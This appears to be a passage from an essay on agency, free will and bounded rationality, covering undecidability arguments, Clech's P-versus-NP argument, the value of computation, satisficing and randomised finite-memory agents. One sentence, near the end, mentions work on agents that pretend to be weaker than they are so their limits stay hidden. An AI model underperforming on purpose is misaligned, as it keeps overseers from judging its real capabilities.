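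Making a decision harder to predict doesn't make it freer either. Suppose a programmer replaces the 7 in the umbrella program's memory with a formula that equals 7 but takes a week to evaluate. An observer who doesn't know the answer would now need a week to predict the program's action, but the program would still compare the same utilities and take the umbrella for the same reason.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to base agency on undecidability, which is a stronger condition than difficulty. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Azadi argues that some questions about the future behaviour of any autonomous system are undecidable, and that this distinguishes autonomous systems from others.

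Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, acts partly on its own logic, and both senses and changes its surroundings. Azadi also assumes that the agent can pursue arbitrary goals, and infers that it can run any computer program, using its surroundings as memory. The agent's starting state could then encode any program, and the question of whether the agent will ever reach a state that represents the program having stopped would be the halting problem.

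The argument depends mostly on the assumption about arbitrary goals, since running any given program is one such goal. The other conditions are easy to meet. A thermostat with a timer has internal states, its own logic and an effect on the room, but it can't run arbitrary programs.

The undecidable question also differs from the question of what an agent will do this morning, because it covers infinitely many starting states and asks what will ever happen. For any one starting state, the answer is yes or no, so a program that just prints the right word answers it correctly. The umbrella agent has to leave the house at eight, so an observer can find out what it will do by running a copy until eight. Even whether a deterministic agent will ever do something is decidable if the agent and its surroundings can be in only finitely many states. With a million possible states, for example, the system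 must start repeating itself within a million steps, and after that nothing new can happen. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real systems don't have.

Undecidability is also not unique to agents. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory and the Game of Life both raise the same undecidable questions. Azadi nevertheless says that no AI system, however complex, can have genuine agency. Something other than undecidability would have to explain the difference between AI systems and genuine agents.

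### Costly computation and sourcehood

In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (September 2026), Jérôme Clech, a French air force colonel and researcher at Sciences Po, rejects the idea that a large amount of computation could make an agent the source of its acts. He requires that several coherent courses of action be possible, that earlier conditions not be enough to cause the one that occurs, and that no one involved in the situation have already identified it exactly. The act must then settle on one course in a way attributable to the agent and not to chance.

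If an agent's internal policy is enough to cause its act, the act fails this test whether the policy takes a second or a billion years to evaluate. Clech points out that the act is still determined even if determining it takes a lot of computation. The act would also fail if every predictor had to contain a near copy of the agent, because the earlier conditions would still fix what the agent does.

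A compatibilist will reject Clech's requirement that earlier conditions not fix the act, but can still agree with him about running time, because how long a process takes doesn't affect whether it determines its result. Krumm and Müller, who are looking for a kind of sourcehood compatible with determinism, set running time aside for a similar reason.

### Free choices and P versus NP

Clech also argues that if there are free choices of a certain kind, P differs from NP. Here a "fast" program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The argument runs roughly as follows:

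1. Suppose there is an infinite family of choices that are free in Clech's sense, and that a fast program could predict all of them exactly.
2. Someone could install the program in a device that records its prediction before each choice but has no effect on the agent.
3. A device that has no effect on the agent can't make a free choice unfree.
4. But the device would have identified the choice before the agent made it, so the choice would not be free in Clech's sense. There is therefore no such program.
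5. Suppose also that each choice leaves a short record that a fast program can check, and that no possible record of a different choice would pass the check.
6. If P equalled NP, a fast program could construct a valid record before the choice and read the choice off it.
7. This would be a fast way to predict the choices, which the fourth step rules out. So P differs from NP.

This does not prove that P differs from NP, and Clech does not say that it does. He hasn't shown that human decisions, or any others, meet the conditions. Observing people couldn't show this, because no finite set of observations can rule out a fast program for an infinite family of choices. A proof that some family of choices meets the conditions would settle P versus NP.

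Some of the conditions are also doubtful. The device in the second step is much like the forecast that the researchers lock in a drawer while Bob decides. Clech recognises that one can reject either the third step or the idea that an act is free only if nothing identifies it in advance. That idea seems easier to give up, since a forecast that Bob never sees does not reduce his control.

The fifth step is harder to reconcile with free choice as Clech defines it. Which records would pass the check is a mathematical fact that holds before anyone acts, and Clech proves that a slow search through all possible records would reveal the choice in advance. He replies that a computable pattern in people's choices need not cause them. But then agents who could have chosen differently would have to match a calculable answer on infinitely many occasions, with nothing to make them do so. Clech also needs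 there to be no valid record of a choice the agent didn't make, which ordinary records don't guarantee. A valid digital signature may be good evidence of what someone chose, but a valid signature for a different choice could also exist.

Two companion papers by Clech treat unpredictability differently. *Computational free will as global selection* (2026) defines "computational free will" partly by the absence of a fast predictor, so it assumes that prediction is hard rather than showing it. *Ontological free will as incompressible information adjunction* (2026) adds the axiom that an agent's actual choices are almost incompressible, which means roughly that they can't be reproduced from a description much shorter than the full list. A long series of fair coin tosses almost certainly has this property too.

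## How limited computation changes the decision

So far, the umbrella agent has had to multiply its credences by its utilities before it knew what to do. An ideal expected utility maximiser wouldn't need to do this calculation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that such an agent already gives credence 1 to everything its evidence entails. If the evidence entails that taking the umbrella is best, the agent is certain of this from the start.

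Real agents fall well short of this, since most people have to try some divisions to find out whether 8,633 is prime. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either one player has a strategy that always wins or both can force a draw. Two ideal agents who cared only about winning would know which is true, so before the first move either they would agree to a draw or one would resign.

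An ideal maximiser therefore has nothing to deliberate about, as Hájek noted, but a bounded agent has to deliberate and also decide when to stop.

### What a calculation is worth

Suppose an agent can take option A, which is worth 10, or option B, which is worth either 4 or 14. The agent's knowledge implies which value B has, but working it out would take a long calculation. Until it does the calculation, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each value. B's expected utility is then 9, so an agent that has to act now takes A.

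If the agent calculates first, it will take B when B turns out to be worth 14, and A when it doesn't. Before it starts, it therefore expects 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. In general,

value of a computation = expected utility of the best option after it − expected utility of the best option now − cost of the computation

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a broader version by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, which also counts any further computations the agent might do later. If the calculation about B uses up 1 unit of utility, its value is 12 − 10 − 1 = 1, and the agent should do it. If it uses up 3, its value is −1, and the agent should take A straight away.

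The calculation is useful only because it might change what the agent does. If B were worth either 4 or 9, the agent would choose A whatever the result, so it would have no reason to calculate even if doing so used no resources.

Suppose B's value was 14 all along. An agent that knew this would take B immediately and get 14, whereas one that calculated first, losing 1 unit of utility in the process, would get 13. Schwarz makes a related point by treating "calculate, then take whichever comes out best" as a third option. If calculating lowers the payoff at all, taking one of the other two options directly is generally better, but a bounded agent can't use this fact to choose because it doesn't know which one.

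Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give an example of information that is worth buying only because it makes an answer easier to find. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell the first 20. On the usual definition of the value of information, these digits are worth nothing, because they don't change the buyer's credences about the secret number. But they reduce the combinations she might have to try from about a trillion to about a million.

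Halpern and Pass represent this kind of ignorance with "impossible" states. If B is worth 14, a state in which the calculation yields 4 contradicts mathematics, but the agent needs such a state for its credences to represent what it hasn't worked out.

### Knowing when to stop

Most deliberation takes more than one step. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove that an agent that chooses its computations optimally should expect to take no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per step. In the example, perfect information is worth 2, so if each step reduces utility by 0.1, the agent should expect to take at most 20 steps.

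This limits only the average amount of utility lost to computation. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent considers both rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option repeatedly, losing a little utility each time. Whenever it has seen equally many successes and failures, its credences are the same as at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again. An unlucky agent can therefore lose more utility to simulation than the decision was worth without making a mistake, although the probability that it never stops is zero. Agents that look only one step ahead tend to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change which option looks best.

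A bounded agent may also have to act before it knows which option is best. *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues that such an agent can never know that two options tie exactly, so it should use any spare computing power to compare them more precisely instead of letting a lesser concern decide. This advice makes sense only if the computing power is spare. If the agent could use its time or computing power for something else, it should stop comparing once it expects to gain more from that other use. It then has to pick, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, even though its utilities may favour one of the options. So bounded agents probably pick much more often than the rarity of exact ties would suggest.

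### Deciding how to decide

To find out that the calculation about B was worth doing, the agent had to do another calculation. Suppose the main calculation reduces the agent's utility by 1 and this second one reduces it by 0.5. The agent now expects 12 − 1 − 0.5 = 10.5, which is still better than taking A without thinking. If it also calculates whether the second calculation is worth doing, and loses another 0.5, it expects only 10. One more level leaves it worse off than not thinking at all. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin points out that people do stop at some level in daily life, and that the problem is to explain why stopping there is rational.

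In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) follows the regress of deciding how to decide through infinitely many levels and beyond to construct a model of how an agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. In this model, the agent must choose the option it perceives as best. Economists can therefore describe limited reasoners as choosing optimally without contradiction, but the model doesn't provide a rule for when an agent with ten seconds left should stop thinking.

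The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed that real agents satisfice, meaning they stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. An agent that aims for at least 10 can take A without investigating B. If it aims for 12, it has to investigate B, and lower its aim if B turns out to be worth 4. Satisficing stops the regress as long as the agent takes its aim as given. If it tries to work out the best aim, it is again deciding how to decide.

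Simon's idea also affects how we judge decisions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that we may need to judge a decision relative to the information, time and resources the agent had when it decided. By that standard, an agent that takes A because calculating would reduce its utility by 3 has decided well, even if B was worth 14. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses the puzzle that sensible deliberation can apparently lead to an irrational act. One response is to relax the standards for acts, and another is to judge an act by the deliberation that produced it.

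The statistician I. J. Good proposed "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The formula for the value of a computation applies this idea one computation at a time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that finding the best course of deliberation is often harder than the original problem. In chess, for example, a player that is rational in Good's sense examines the positions that lead it to the best move in the time available, but working out which positions to examine could take longer than the game.

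Russell and Subramanian's own standard, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of to actions or deliberations. An agent is bounded-optimal if, of all the programs its machine can run, it has the one with the highest expected utility in the environments it will face. In a simple example of theirs, a machine has three procedures for making a decision:

| Procedure | Seconds needed | Quality of the decision |
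|---|---|---|
| Crude | 2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 7 | 0.7 |

If the machine always has exactly six seconds, the best program runs only the medium procedure. It spends no time choosing a procedure, so there is no regress inside the agent.

The regress may have just moved to the designer, who also has limited time. Russell and Subramanian note that some program that fits on an eight-megabyte computer must have the best expected results in tournament chess, though they cannot say which. But a program can be the best for its machine even if nobody has proved it, so its decision to stop computing can be good even if nobody has checked it. This answers the regress if rationality depends on how well a procedure works, but it won't satisfy a philosopher who thinks rational agents must have their own reasons for stopping.

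### Who chose the program

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. They also say that designers control programs. The real choice may therefore seem to have been the designer's, or nobody's if the program evolved by natural selection, which has no aims and does not compare options.

That conclusion is premature. Kalai and Solan mention in *Randomization and Simplification* that a capable manager might give a subordinate a simple decision rule. A subordinate told to "always take A" has nothing to work out. But if the rule is "check B whenever that costs less than 2", her choice depends on what she finds, and the manager may not know whether she will take A or B. A designer who installs a program of the second kind has settled how the agent will decide, but the agent still has to work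 out which option to take.

Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee that the agent will do any such thinking, because how much it deliberates depends on how much computation its machine can do. On a very slow machine, the best program for the umbrella agent might be the two-line table of forecasts and actions, and an agent running that table has no options by McCarthy's test.

People partly design their own decision procedures. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who has decided to walk to the shop for soap keeps walking unless she learns something surprising, which is usually a way to maximise expected utility that takes little computation. In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy develops a similar idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person who makes a plan simplifies her later decisions, because the plan rules out conflicting options and helps fix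 how much detail to consider about the rest. But she made the plan using habits of thought she already had, and if we trace those back far enough, we reach some that she didn't select. She is therefore the source of her methods to a greater degree than the umbrella program is of its own, but only partly, just as she is only partly the source of what she wants.

### Behaviour that looks irrational

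*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) compares two ways of modelling limited agents. In the first, the agent chooses an algorithm and loses utility for its complexity, which might be its running time, its memory use or the difficulty of thinking of it. In one example, someone wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and receives $1 for passing. An ideal agent would never pass, but a person without a computer would sensibly pass on all but the easiest numbers.

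This model predicts that people will give too much weight to first impressions. Say that a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false, and that a correct guess is worth 1. The agent can read signals about the fact, each of which is right with probability 0.7 and costs 0.03 to read. If it has to settle in advance how many to read, and then sides with the majority, it can expect the following:

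| Signals read | Chance of guessing correctly | Cost of reading | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

Reading three signals is very slightly better than reading five, so the agent should read three and ignore any that come later. This looks closed-minded to an onlooker for whom reading takes no effort.

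Two agents given the same evidence can also reach different conclusions if their initial beliefs differ slightly and each stops reading when it is confident enough. If the early evidence favours one view and the later evidence favours the other more strongly, the agent that began closer to the first view may stop before it reaches the later evidence. Halpern and Pass explain attachment to the status quo in a similar way. When Harvard introduced new health plans, professors who already had a plan took up the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. Someone with an acceptable plan may reasonably decide that comparing the others isn't worth the effort.

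In the second model, thinking does not reduce the agent's utility, but the agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as signals arrive. The economist Andrea Wilson worked out the best automaton of each size for an agent that must eventually make a single judgement, such as a juror's verdict. It changes state only in response to the two most informative kinds of signal, and it rarely leaves either of its extreme states after reaching it.

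Suppose two such jurors each have five states, from 0 (convinced of innocence) to 4 (convinced of guilt), and the defendant is guilty. One juror starts in state 1 and the other in state 2. The early evidence points towards innocence and moves them to states 0 and 1. When the later evidence points to guilt, the first juror stays at 0 while the second moves up to 4. Both have seen the same evidence in the same order, and both have made the best possible use of a small memory. A juror with unlimited memory could have counted the signals, and their order would not have mattered.

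Halpern and colleagues extend the model to a changing world. A safe action always pays 0, while a risky one pays 1 when conditions are good and −1 when they are bad. Conditions switch with probability 0.001 per round, and the agent learns about them only by taking the risky action. Even an agent that always knew the conditions could average only 0.5. An automaton with five states averages more than 0.4, and one with two states more than 0.15, whereas acting at random averages 0. Halpern, Pass and Seeman report in *I'm Doing as Well as I Can* that such automata also qualitatively reproduce how people behaved in experiments. In *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, Liu and Halpern (2020) set out to test the same explanation of apparent irrationality on choices among slot machines with unknown payouts.

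These models show that many biases could be rational given an agent's limits. It is harder to establish that they are rational, because Halpern and Pass leave the measure of complexity open, and one could excuse almost any mistake by choosing suitable computational costs. Halpern and colleagues call for research into realistic cost models and suggest that experiments could test them. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) also acknowledges that its framework assumes agents know the computational cost of each algorithm, although working this out would itself take computation. It adds that the framework could include a cost for thinking up options, as when a chess player looks for interesting lines of play.

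The models weaken one argument for free will. List took the fact that people sometimes act against their preferences as a sign that beliefs and preferences don't fully determine what they do. Beliefs and preferences alone may not, but they might do so together with the time and effort that thinking takes and the size of a person's memory. For example, a juror who ignores good evidence may be exactly following a rule other than the ideal one.

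### When a coin helps

Tossing a coin gains an ideal maximiser nothing unless something responds to the toss, but it can help an agent with limited memory. Kalai and Solan illustrate this with a mayor whose town has weather that repeats the pattern rain, rain, sun for ever. Each morning she takes her umbrella or leaves it, and she scores 1 if her choice suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. Her memory has only two states, "take" and "leave", and she can move between them only when she sees the day's weather.

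If she moves by a deterministic rule, she can be right on at most two days in three, for instance by always taking the umbrella. Suppose instead that she moves to "take" after every sunny day. After a rainy day in "take", she tosses a coin to decide whether to stay there or move to "leave", and once in "leave" she stays until the sun comes out. She is certain to be right on the first rainy day, has a 1/2 chance on the second and a 3/4 chance on the sunny day, so on average she is right three-quarters of the time.

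The improvement comes from the one cycle in four in which the coin makes the mayor take the umbrella twice and then leave it, which is right on all three days. No deterministic rule with two states can produce this sequence, because it would have to treat the two rainy days differently without storing which was which. The coin doesn't help if 197 consecutive days of rain alternate with 168 consecutive days of sun. The mayor then does best to go by yesterday's weather, which fails only twice a year.

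*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) argues that this advantage of randomising is widespread, even for agents whose only limitation is memory. In its example, an agent watches a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time and has to say which. The best deterministic agent with two states is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500. A two-state agent that sometimes switches its answer at random remains right at least 77% of the time. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves a more extreme result. For any size of memory, there are problems on which every deterministic agent of that size does little better than chance, while a randomising agent with two states is nearly always right.

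More memory can replace the randomness, however. The mayor would need only one more state to be right every day. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) shows that for each problem of this kind, some fixed number of extra bits lets a deterministic agent beat the best randomising one.

Unlike the faulty maximiser, whose random lapses lowered its expected utility, the mayor has a good reason to use chance in her decisions. This still gives her no special control over what she does on the second rainy day, because the coin determines that. She also doesn't need real indeterminism. Icard notes that for some purposes an agent can check whether the second hand of a clock shows an odd or even number, and this would work just as well in a deterministic world.

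### The ideal agent as a limiting case

Some recent theories describe ideal and limited agents with a single formula. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) models an agent as a channel that can carry only so much information from its situation to its action. The agent takes each action a with a probability proportional to

P₀(a) × exp(β × U(a))

where P₀(a) is how likely the action is out of habit, U(a) is its value, and β is higher the cheaper information is. Suppose the umbrella agent values taking the umbrella at 7 and leaving it at 5, and has no habit either way. It takes the umbrella with a probability of 73% if β is 0.5, 88% if β is 1, and 99.8% if β is 3. At 0 it acts purely from habit, and as β grows without limit it becomes a perfect maximiser.

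On this model, every real agent has some probability of taking each of its options. This may not give the agent open alternatives, because the less valuable actions are errors that it would avoid if processing information took fewer resources. The formula also doesn't show whether the probabilities reflect real chance or just details that the model leaves out.

Other recent work separates an agent's aims from its ability to carry them out. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) defines an agent's level of rationality as its capacity to execute complex strategies, regardless of its prior or information. It also considers agents that pretend to be weaker than they are, whose behaviour alone may not reveal their limits. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) leaves the prior and the utility function unchanged, so the best action is already fixed, as with option B, and examines whether any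 algorithm could feasibly find it.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) measures how much help an agent would need by the length of the shortest extra input that would let it reach a required standard within a given amount of work. For someone with time to try a million combinations of the safe, 20 digits would be enough. The paper contrasts agents with limited computation with AIXI, a theoretical ideal that considers every computable environment and ignores how much computation this takes.

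*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures wasted thought in AI agents by dividing the effort an agent spends by the minimum the task requires. The researchers know this minimum, but an agent that has just received the task would have to work it out, which would take more effort.

### Thinking that makes a difference

Limited computation gives an agent's thinking a causal role that it can't have in an ideal maximiser. Suppose B is worth 14 and calculating reduces the payoff by 1. The agent calculates and takes B, but would have taken A if interrupted. This helps a compatibilist who wants actions to depend on deliberation, and unlike computational sourcehood, it doesn't require a predictor to reproduce the agent's thinking.

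But the thinking is just as determined as the action. The agent's program, its credences and the resources the calculation requires determine that it will do the calculation, and the result follows mathematically. The agent decides how long to think the same way it decides everything else, so Buchanan could call the deliberation "programmed" too. An incompatibilist who sees no choice in a determined action has no reason to see one in the determined thinking that leads to it.

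A slower agent stays uncertain for longer about what it will do, so more options remain open to it in the epistemic sense, but this doesn't seem to make it any freer. If doing the calculation would lower its utility by 3, the agent takes A without ever finding out that B was better. By its own utilities, it would give up as much as 1 unit for a machine that reduced that loss to 1, even though it would then know sooner which option it was going to take.
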